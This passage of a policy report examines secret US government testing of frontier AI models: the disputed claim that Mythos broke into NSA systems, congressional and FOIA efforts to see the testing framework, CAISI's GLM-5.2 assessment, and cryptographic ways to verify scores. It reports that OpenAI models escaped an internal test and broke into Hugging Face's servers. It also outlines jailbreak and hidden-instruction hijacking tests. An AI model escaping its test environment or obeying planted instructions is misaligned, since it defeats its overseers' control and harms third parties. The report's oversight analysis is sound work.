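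Warner also sits on the Finance and Banking Committees, and he was already arguing with the administration about AI testing. At a Finance Committee hearing on 3 June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him that Executive Order 14409 struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). At the Banking Committee's hearing on 11 June, Warner called for mandatory tests before release. As a reason, he said Rudd had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

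The Economist quoted Warner a few days later but omitted the conditions of the test. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* then reported that he had spoken at an Intelligence Committee hearing. The Economist had mentioned that committee only to explain who Warner was. The mistake could lead readers to give his remark more weight than if they knew he had made it at a hearing on AI and the economy.

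By the weekend of 20 June, people were sharing the quotation on social media as proof that Mythos had hacked the NSA. The blog Virtual Uncle described a screenshot captioned "BREAKING: NSA confirms", although the agency had confirmed nothing. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, responded that readers should not take the remark literally. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, he wrote that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and he regretted leaving out the caveats.

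The correction also changed when it was repeated. Joshi's "surely" suggests he was making an informed guess. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* presented the guess as fact and changed his "other tools" to "other defensive tools". The article also dated the test to 11 June, the day Warner spoke, and suggested that the test explained the export order of 12 June. The wrong date made this connection look much stronger than it was.

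On 23 June, an anonymous US official gave a different account in the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Someone who finds a flaw still has to turn it into a working attack and get past any other defences. According to DiMolfetta, a US official also told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd.

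| Version | What it kept | What it lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Warner, 11 June | Rudd as the source, and the speed | The difference between finding flaws and breaking in, if the official is right |
| The Economist, mid-June | Warner's words, with his name and Rudd's | The conditions of the test |
| Security Affairs | The Economist's sentence | The correct hearing |
| Social media posts, about 20 June | The claim of a break-in | The fact that it was a test, and that the claim came from a senator |
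| Joshi's correction, 21 June | A warning that conditions mattered | Any firm information about those conditions |
| Tom's Hardware, about 22 June | The fact that it was an authorised test | The correct date, and Joshi's uncertainty |
| Official quoted by the Associated Press, 23 June | The test, the speed, and the difference between finding and exploiting flaws | The number of systems, and whether Mythos broke into any of them later |

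Warner claimed that Mythos broke into almost all the classified systems within hours. The official confirmed only that something happened within hours. That does not prove Warner wrong, because Mythos could have found the flaws in a few hours and exploited them the next day. Both also had reasons to choose their words carefully. Warner wanted stricter testing, and an official would not want the public to think that the government's most sensitive networks were easy to break into. The NSA declined to comment.

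The model's starting point matters as much as the verb. Agencies generally keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so the testers probably placed Mythos inside or gave it a way in. If Mythos started with inside access, as some later reports said, the exercise, like the invented network test, shows only what an attacker could do after getting in. That would still be worrying, because spies get into classified networks and employees sometimes betray their employers.

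It is also impossible to tell who made the first mistake. Rudd may have spoken imprecisely, or Warner may have misremembered a technical briefing. An agency could reduce the risk of such mistakes by ending a briefing with an approved sentence for members to use in public. Based on the official's account, it might have read: "In an authorised test, the model found flaws in sensitive government systems within hours, but we are not saying that it broke into them in that time." Warner could still have used this sentence to argue for mandatory tests.

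### What legislators have asked for

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 30 June, after reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" and to have it work alongside the NSA, but he did not ask for any reports to Congress. He argued that CAISI's public work on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

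The most detailed request came from five Democrats: Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, they put nine questions to six senior officials and asked for answers within 30 days. They wanted to know, among other things:

- what standards the government uses to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict
- how it tells an isolated jailbreak from a flaw that a developer can repair, or from an ability that is too dangerous to release
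- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
- how a developer can see the case against it, reply with technical evidence and appeal
- how officials keep records when they informally tell a developer to change its model

The last question matters because an instruction given by telephone may leave Congress nothing to review. The senators also asked about the NSA's role but did not address the letter to Rudd or the Defense Department.

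The five wanted an unclassified reply, "with a classified annex if necessary". Warner, Gillibrand and Kelly sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), so they could already ask for classified briefings. But they also wanted Congress to pass a law on model testing, and they can share an unclassified reply with the colleagues and aides who would write it. They did not ask for the results of any particular test.

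Much of what the senators wanted to know did not seem to be secret, since the White House had called its voluntary framework unclassified. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the developers that commented on a draft persuaded the White House not to interfere with some of the comparison tests they run during development. On the day of the senators' letter, the administration announced that the framework was finished but did not say what was in it or who had seen it (Fortune, 2026). The administration had therefore involved the companies it planned to test before it answered basic questions from senators.

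Two days later, the Republican senator Jim Banks wrote to Bessent about unreleased AI models. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), from his office, links the letter to incidents in which such models got into other organisations' systems. His interest suggests that a reporting requirement could attract support from both parties.

On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, mostly about Chinese models and CAISI's lack of a permanent director. Writing on behalf of the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he asked why the White House had removed two CAISI directors since April, the first after four days, though he also wrote that the second had resigned. He also asked why CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements and why officials had blocked its reports, and he requested answers by 1 September.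 His committee investigates competition with China but cannot write legislation, so it would have to pass anything it learned to other committees.

By early September, the deadlines in the two August letters had passed or were about to pass. Whether or not the senators received a reply, the administration did not immediately publish the framework. In a coalition letter that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, still called for its release and argued that policymakers needed full access while they worked on AI legislation.

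### Whether anyone has to report to Congress

One criticism of Executive Order 14409 is that it creates no duty to report test results to Congress. The order's clause on sharing assessments does not mention Congress, which supports this criticism. A president could order regular reports to Congress, but a later president could cancel them just as easily.

The order does not reduce Congress's existing legal rights. The intelligence committees can still rely on the 1947 act, but it covers "intelligence activities", and the NSA's benchmark may not count as one. NSA analysts who study how foreign spies use a model are plainly doing intelligence work, but if they score an American company's product on a set of hacking tasks, the agency could call that cybersecurity work. In practice, the NSA would find it hard to refuse the committees that write its annual authorisation bill. The Commerce and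 Banking committees have less influence over the agency.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme that includes classified tests. The department would give developers formal reports on their results. It would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight based on what it had learned. Congress would get the department's conclusions, but not necessarily the result of each test. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

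In December 2019, Congress passed a law requiring annual reports on a similar secret process, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process for software flaws. The intelligence committees receive the detailed version, while the public is told only how many flaws were disclosed. The public figures for 2023 did not include how many flaws were kept secret.

A law on AI tests could avoid that weakness by requiring the NSA to report both how many models it tested and how many it labelled as covered, and both how many serious weaknesses it found and how many it described to the developer in enough detail to fix. These totals would reveal little about any one model if the NSA tested enough of them. If it tested only three or four a year, a reader might guess which models the figures described, so the agency might have to combine several years or give the smallest numbers only to the intelligence committees.

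Congress could ask GAO to assess whether the tests were any good, since totals would not show this. GAO has cleared staff and often publishes an unclassified version of a secret report. Its auditors could read the questions, check the scoring and ask developers whether the warnings they received were useful. Members of the Commerce and Banking committees, and their uncleared aides, could then read an assessment by people who had seen the evidence and did not work for the NSA.

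## What the public is told

The public has no right to hear about a classified test. It depends on what government testers choose to publish and what outsiders can get through freedom of information requests. In the summer of 2026, the US government published a 21-page assessment of a Chinese model but withheld its rules for testing American models, though an official had described those rules as unclassified.

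### What a government test report contains

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai, a Beijing company, released on 16 June. The model is open-weight, so CAISI could download it and run its tests without the company's help.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By that measure, it was about six months behind the leading American models overall and four months behind in hacking.

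To make these comparisons, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school and psychological testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the results of many models on many tests. The chance of a correct answer is:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

CAISI's charts use a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. With this method, CAISI can compare models that did not all take the same tests.

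The report also gives the individual scores, including those of three American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into attacks) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

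ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the percentage of possible steps it completes, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. That sample is small, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

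GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so readers can't tell how much they would help someone making a weapon. Marking the answers would have made the document more sensitive, for the same reason that a physicist's marks on a model's bomb designs are sensitive.

In another test, CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether they could make the model carry out an attacker's task. None of the publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also withstood automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the American models.

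CAISI kept some of its questions private:

| Test | What readers learn | What CAISI kept private |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench | The type of task and the scores | The tasks |
| Hijacking | The setting, the number of public attacks tried, and the success rates | The test itself |
| Hacking safeguards | The number and type of requests, and how often models complied | The wording of the requests |
| Biology safeguards | How often models complied, and in how much detail | The questions |

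The private tests make one of CAISI's criticisms difficult to check. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI found it significantly below even Opus 4.6's on one of CAISI's own software tests, which had not leaked into training data. The test was presumably PortBench, which outsiders cannot run.

Outsiders can check much of the rest. CAISI disclosed the model version, the computing budget for several tests, and a special prompt that raised the mathematics scores by 5–10%. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set up the model properly. A university with enough hardware could repeat ExploitBench and dispute CAISI's result.

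### The order to stop publishing

CAISI published this report after officials had told it to pause such reports. On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while it carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction.

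The Journal's sources described growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also described a dispute over responsibilities, because some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

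The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have finished or revised it at least five weeks after the news of the halt. The halt had probably not ended by then. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still described CAISI as barred from publishing its assessments, and in August Representative Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary why officials had blocked its reports.

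Officials probably either made an exception for Chinese models or never meant the pause to cover them. CAISI had no testing agreement with Z.ai to protect, and anyone could already download GLM-5.2. The finding that GLM-5.2 lagged behind American models also suited the administration. Officials may instead have lifted the pause for a single report after Senator Budd asked them on 30 June to let CAISI resume publishing. Officials have confirmed neither explanation.

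CAISI did publish some results on American models under the exception. It measured the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off, although the models' trained tendency to refuse remained. Ordinary users could not have produced these results, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations. If CAISI could safely publish them, it is hard to see why an overall cyber score for a released model must always be secret.

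It is less clear whether CAISI has published a report devoted to an American model since June. Developers have reported some of its opinions. Anthropic, for example, wrote that CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". But readers have to trust the company's choice of quotation, and they don't get scores or error margins like those CAISI provided for GLM-5.2.

### The unpublished testing framework

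The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing covered frontier models by the start of August. The framework sets out how developers and the government are supposed to deal with each other. The benchmark and the threshold are separate and secret. Executive Order 14409 neither calls for the framework to be classified nor requires its publication.

On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished text with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details, leaving allied governments, researchers and other companies to guess at them.

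Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump’s AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework describes a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the government's 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and a detailed log of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

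Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. A nearly finished model gives testers a better idea of what the public will get. But if testers find a serious weakness, the developer has little time to fix it before the planned release.

None of these leaked details would obviously help a hacker. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that the administration's defenders have cited national security and ongoing changes to the document. The second reason is weak because agencies often publish drafts and revise them later.

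Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works." In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

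On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms, and under what legal authority. The agencies were the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls.

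Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the rules of the programme and says the group is not asking for classified information, including the secret benchmarks and thresholds.

The lawyers also asked for a fast decision, with any records due by 30 September. New models were going through the review every few weeks, so by the time a slow answer arrived, the process would already have affected several releases. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) adds that California legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. The National Cyber Director's office had told Protect Democracy that it would need more than the usual 20 days because of "limited resources".

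The science office quickly handed over the first records, but the 132 pages it released in mid-September were almost entirely redacted. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who published some of them, could learn little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

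Protect Democracy and the government then reached an agreement. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms companies had received for joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

On 30 October, the government refused to release anything in these categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal on 2 November. The National Cyber Director's office, answering for all four agencies, had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages, and claimed that it could not separate out any part for release. The details are in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

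| Records | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying approved trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

This list is a Vaughn index, which agencies use in court to justify withholding records. It is named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*. The list reveals more than the 132 redacted pages did. Its dates show, for instance, that officials were already approving trusted partners about five weeks before they finished the framework.

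The government cited the May draft as its record of the programmes' legal authority, though the President did not sign the final order until 2 June. The index listed no terms for joining Gold Eagle. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

### What the exemptions cover

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request federal records, with nine exemptions. The government relied on four of them, all of which could also apply to records of AI tests:

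| Exemption | What it protects | Example from an AI test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | The NSA's secret questions and scores | Officials must have followed the classification rules |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret | Restricted Data in NNSA's results | The other law must cover that kind of information |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the government | Details of a developer's model | The business must normally keep the information private |
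| 5 | Internal advice, legal advice and presidential communications | A draft test report | Protection for deliberations does not normally cover a final policy |

An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016, it has been allowed to withhold the exempt parts only if it foresees actual harm from release or another law forbids disclosure. A judge can read the documents privately and order their release, but American courts usually give officials a lot of latitude on national security.

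Exemption 3 is especially broad for the NSA. The National Security Agency Act of 1959 allows the agency to withhold information about its activities even when it is unclassified. So even if the NSA's classification guide listed a model's overall score as unclassified, the agency could refuse a public request for it.

In August, a White House official told reporters that the framework was unclassified, but in October the government withheld it under Exemption 1, which applies only to classified information. The official may have been wrong or may have been describing only part of the text, or officials may have classified it later. Order 13526 allows them to classify documents after someone requests them, but only one at a time and with a senior official's involvement.

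The letter doesn't settle the question. Bot Mutiny quotes it as warning of "grave damage to national security", which matches none of the three levels in Order 13526 ("damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage").

The meetings on 4 August also make it harder to defend withholding all seven pages. If the whole document was classified at the time, only cleared people with a need to know were allowed to read it. If uncleared company staff read some of it, the government would have to explain why the public can't see the same passages. Still, a judge would probably give more weight to a sworn statement from a responsible official than to an anonymous remark to reporters.

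The government also claimed Exemption 5, which could protect drafts and advice to the President. But a finished set of rules is no longer a deliberation, and sharing it with companies makes it look less like internal advice. For Exemption 3, the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects details of cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. That law seems unlikely to cover a complete set of procedures that the government wrote itself.

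The government has a better case for withholding the names of trusted partners. It says it took the names from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted, and Exemption 4 typically protects such lists. But the government also approved each partner, and Protect Democracy wants to examine those approvals. Officials could explain how they choose partners without naming any.

### How the British institute publishes

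UK AISI tests American models too, and some of its findings reach the public through the developers' system cards. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some too. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models, and developers may not have had permission to publish its findings.

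A developer can report that testers found a weakness without showing how to exploit it, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it disclosed that UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks. But developers write their own system cards, so readers depend on them to include unfavorable findings. UK AISI has also published cyber results itself, including those it released with its American counterpart in November 2024.

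The difference between the two countries is partly one of resources. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It also appears to have more influence within its government, and works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

American secrecy achieves less when Britain publishes its own evaluation findings. If UK AISI reports that a model can take over a well-defended network, a foreign intelligence service can tell that the model is worth stealing without knowing the NSA's score. The report also gives American readers an independent warning.

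That source could disappear, however. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI might have to wait for a model's release to test it, and would probably lose access to versions without safeguards.

### The case for and against publishing

A public report can help criminals choose their tools. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI reported that the free model has hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and helped build attacks in all ten tasks. But a criminal could learn much of this by downloading the model and trying it, while a network manager at a small hospital has less time to do that and needs the warning more.

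The names of trusted partners are sensitive for the same reason as a high score for an unreleased model. A list of every organisation with early access to a powerful hacking model would show thieves where else they could steal it, and a small utility company may be an easier target than an AI developer. These risks justify delaying some results and withholding current names, but not hiding the rules for choosing partners.

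Publication can also hurt a developer's business. A poor government score might drive customers to a rival, and the developer could not answer it properly if the evidence was secret. The American programme depends on developers volunteering their unreleased models, so a company that expected a damaging report might withhold its own. This risk seems manageable, since OpenAI and Anthropic have kept working with UK AISI and list its findings in their own documents. They may be more willing to cooperate if they can fix the weaknesses first.

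Publishing findings has drawbacks, but it lets outsiders catch mistakes. If a report gives the conditions of a test, researchers can spot a flaw in the setup and discount the result or ask for another test. Only people with access to the file could notice the same flaw in a classified NSA test. Even a limited report can help. The GLM-5.2 report does not disclose several sets of questions, but it gives enough detail for readers to see which conclusions rest on public tests.

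Publishing results on both American and foreign models would also make the reports more believable. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, so a reader might suspect it of publishing only what makes foreign rivals look bad. CAISI's comparison tables and its praise for GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking reduce that suspicion somewhat, but equally detailed reports on American models would reduce it more.

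Defenders need time to respond as well as accurate information. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. In its complaint, Protect Democracy contrasted this openness with the government's framework, since outside researchers could not tell whether official tests checked for the same kind of failure.

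The comparison is a little unfair to the government because OpenAI was explaining an attack that had already happened, while a test before release may uncover a weakness nobody has exploited yet. Publishing the details too early could cause the attack the test was meant to prevent. But the government could still say that it tests whether models can escape their test environment, without describing any particular escape.

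Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. A trusted partner can use a new model to repair its systems, and perhaps improve its products, before competitors know the model exists. Protect Democracy argues that this invites officials to reward friends and punish critics, and cites the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic. The public record does not show that officials chose any partner unfairly. But a rejected company cannot know whether it failed to meet a rule, and even honest officials would find it hard to prove that they had applied one.

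Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that much of the industry still did not know which models it covered. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out altogether. These smaller developers would have to plan their next models without knowing whether the government might ask for 30 days of access to them, while their largest rivals had already commented on a draft of the rules.

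## Showing a result without revealing the test

An uncleared reader of a government test score normally has to trust the agency that reports it. Some technical methods could replace part of that trust by letting an outsider check that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, while the questions, the answers or both stay secret. NNSA and Anthropic dealt with an easier version of the problem by inventing prompts that contained neither side's secrets, but invented prompts cannot show how a model did on the real test.

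### Publishing scrambled answers

The simplest method is to publish the questions with the correct answers scrambled. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes doing this with a hash function, a program that turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. Computing the string from the text is easy, but nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the string. Websites protect stored passwords the same way.

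The benchmark takes several steps to build and use:

1. Each expert writes questions with exact answers, hashes the answers, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts hash their own answers to these and leave blank any they are unsure about.
3. The auditor throws out questions that too few experts answered, and those on which their hashes differ.
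4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers.
5. Anyone can put the questions to a model, hash its replies and count the matches.

The auditor can tell that the experts agree without seeing an answer, and any reader with access to the model can repeat the test. But a reply that differs from the correct answer by one letter produces a completely different hash. The method therefore suits questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. It would not work for an explanation of a weapon design, or for a hacking task that a model can complete in many ways.

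It also fails if outsiders can guess the answer. Suppose a question asks which chemical element has a certain property. There are only 118 elements, so an attacker can hash all 118 names and see which one matches. To slow this down, Bricman suggests a deliberately laborious hash function that takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary computer's processor. How much this helps depends on the number of possible answers:

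| Answer | Possibilities | Longest search on one core | Longest search on 10,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| A chemical element | 118 | About 2 hours | 1 minute |
| One name from a list of 100,000 chemicals | 100,000 | About 69 days | 10 minutes |
| Six random letters | 309 million | About 590 years | About 3 weeks |

The experts also mix the text of each question into its hash, so an attacker has to start again for every question instead of preparing one list in advance.

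A language model can shorten the search. If it suggests ten answers to a question and one is correct, ten minutes of hashing will identify the correct one. This helps the attacker as much as having a cleared physicist mark the model's answers. Bricman acknowledges this problem and argues that the aim is to make guessing take too much computation to be worthwhile, not to make it impossible.

That may be good enough for a secret that will soon be out of date, such as a software flaw the vendor is about to fix. It is a poor fit for nuclear weapons data, because a published hash stays public while computers get faster, and because NNSA's questions are sensitive even without the answers.

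### Testing inside a sealed processor

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts the data it is working on, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The developer can send in a model and the tester can send in questions without either seeing the other's files. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed record containing a fingerprint of the software running inside.

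OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with other people's private data, tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

1. Each organisation put its confidential files on its own server, along with fake files in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test program using only the fake files.
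3. Both organisations read the program, agreed who would receive the results, and signed their approval.
4. They could check the enclave's attestation through services run by NVIDIA and Microsoft.
5. The servers sent the real files to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the program and returned the results to the researcher.
6. The enclave shut down and erased what was left.

The whole process took 28 minutes, with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% from the hardware. But this was a rehearsal. The "confidential" model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the "confidential" test was five rows of a public biology dataset. The method also did not hide the model's architecture, which a developer would normally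 want to protect.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's use of real secrets in August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from an earlier generation. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts. The testers could not see the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and Google could not see the prompts or the replies.

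For a classified test, the signed record could include the score and fingerprints of the model, the questions and the marking program. A developer could compare the model's fingerprint with that of its own copy to confirm that the NSA had tested the right version. A regulator could confirm that two companies' models had faced the same questions without reading any of them.

The regulator would have to trust the hardware, though. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running AI safety benchmarks this way, acknowledges that the method depends on the hardware suppliers. It also cites BadRAM, a practical attack that tampers with a computer's memory. An agency that ran the enclave in its own secure building would have physical access to the chips, so a sceptical outsider might want the machine independently inspected.

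The fingerprint may also leave something out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious, in a system that uses enclaves to process private messages. In one case, the system loaded some of its settings after taking the fingerprint. An insider could have used those settings to run malicious code without changing the fingerprint.

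Even an enclave that works perfectly can leak the test through its scores. Bricman points out that someone who learns only the total can change one answer, run the test again and see whether the total falls. Before approving a test program, the two sides should therefore agree on how many times anyone may run it.

The closest public link between this work and classified testing is a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined. NIST's *Announcement* (2026), published in March, says the two will study ways to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, and gives national security as one possible reason for confidentiality. It mentions no specific classified test. An agency could have used an enclave for such a test without announcing it, but officials would first have had to approve the enclave for classified material.

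### Proving a score mathematically

A reader who does not want to trust a chip could ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The tester would first publish a commitment to the model, the questions and the marking key, which keeps them hidden and prevents the tester from changing them later. After the test, the tester would publish the score with a proof that the model gets that score on those questions with that marking key. Anyone could check the proof on their own computer.

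To build such a proof, the tester's software turns every step of the model's calculation into equations. Checking them all would take as long as running the model, so the reader's software combines them into polynomials and compares those at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the software picks from *N* points, the chance that it misses a false calculation is

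**P(miss) ≤ d / N**

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system of the same name in which *N* is about 2 × 10^37 for most of these checks. Even if *d* were a million, a false calculation would pass one such check less than once in 10^31 attempts.

These proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters (another word for weights). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a system called FlashProve in November, and suggested that such proofs could help check whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg gives figures for both FlashProve and Sable:

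| System | Model size | Speed on one graphics processor | Proof size | Hides the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | About 44 tokens a second | 141 MB | No |

Proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it, and costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal system needs to read the same text.

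These speeds are fast enough for a multiple-choice test. Suppose a test has 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each, and the model answers each with a single letter. By default, FlashProve checks only the one token that follows the text, which is enough for a single-letter answer. One processor could prove all 500 answers in about 77 minutes.

FlashProve and Sable prove that a model gave a particular answer, not what score it earned, and they are meant for a customer who already knows the question and the answer. For a secret test, the tester would have to hide the question and the answer and also prove that the marking was correct. Proving the marking is easy if a program only compares letters with a key. If a second AI model marks the answers, the tester also has to prove that this model ran correctly. No proof of this kind can cover a human expert's judgment, although the expert could sign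 the marks.

Hacking tests are harder still. Solberg's longest proof covered 16,384 tokens and took nearly seven minutes, but a model working its way through a network can produce far more text. The proof would also cover only the model's commands, so the tester could prove that the model typed a command to take over a server, but not that the command worked. Song says that FlashProve-Next, a proposed successor to FlashProve, does not guarantee that results from outside tools are true.

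FlashProve and Sable also prove the behaviour of a modified copy of the model, not the one customers use. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of the calculations. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so these systems use a version of the model that works only in whole numbers. FlashProve's version produces a different next token from the original about 7% to 9% of the time. On a general knowledge exam, Sable's versions of two models scored about 1.5 percentage points lower than the originals. This small difference could still put a model on the other side of a threshold.

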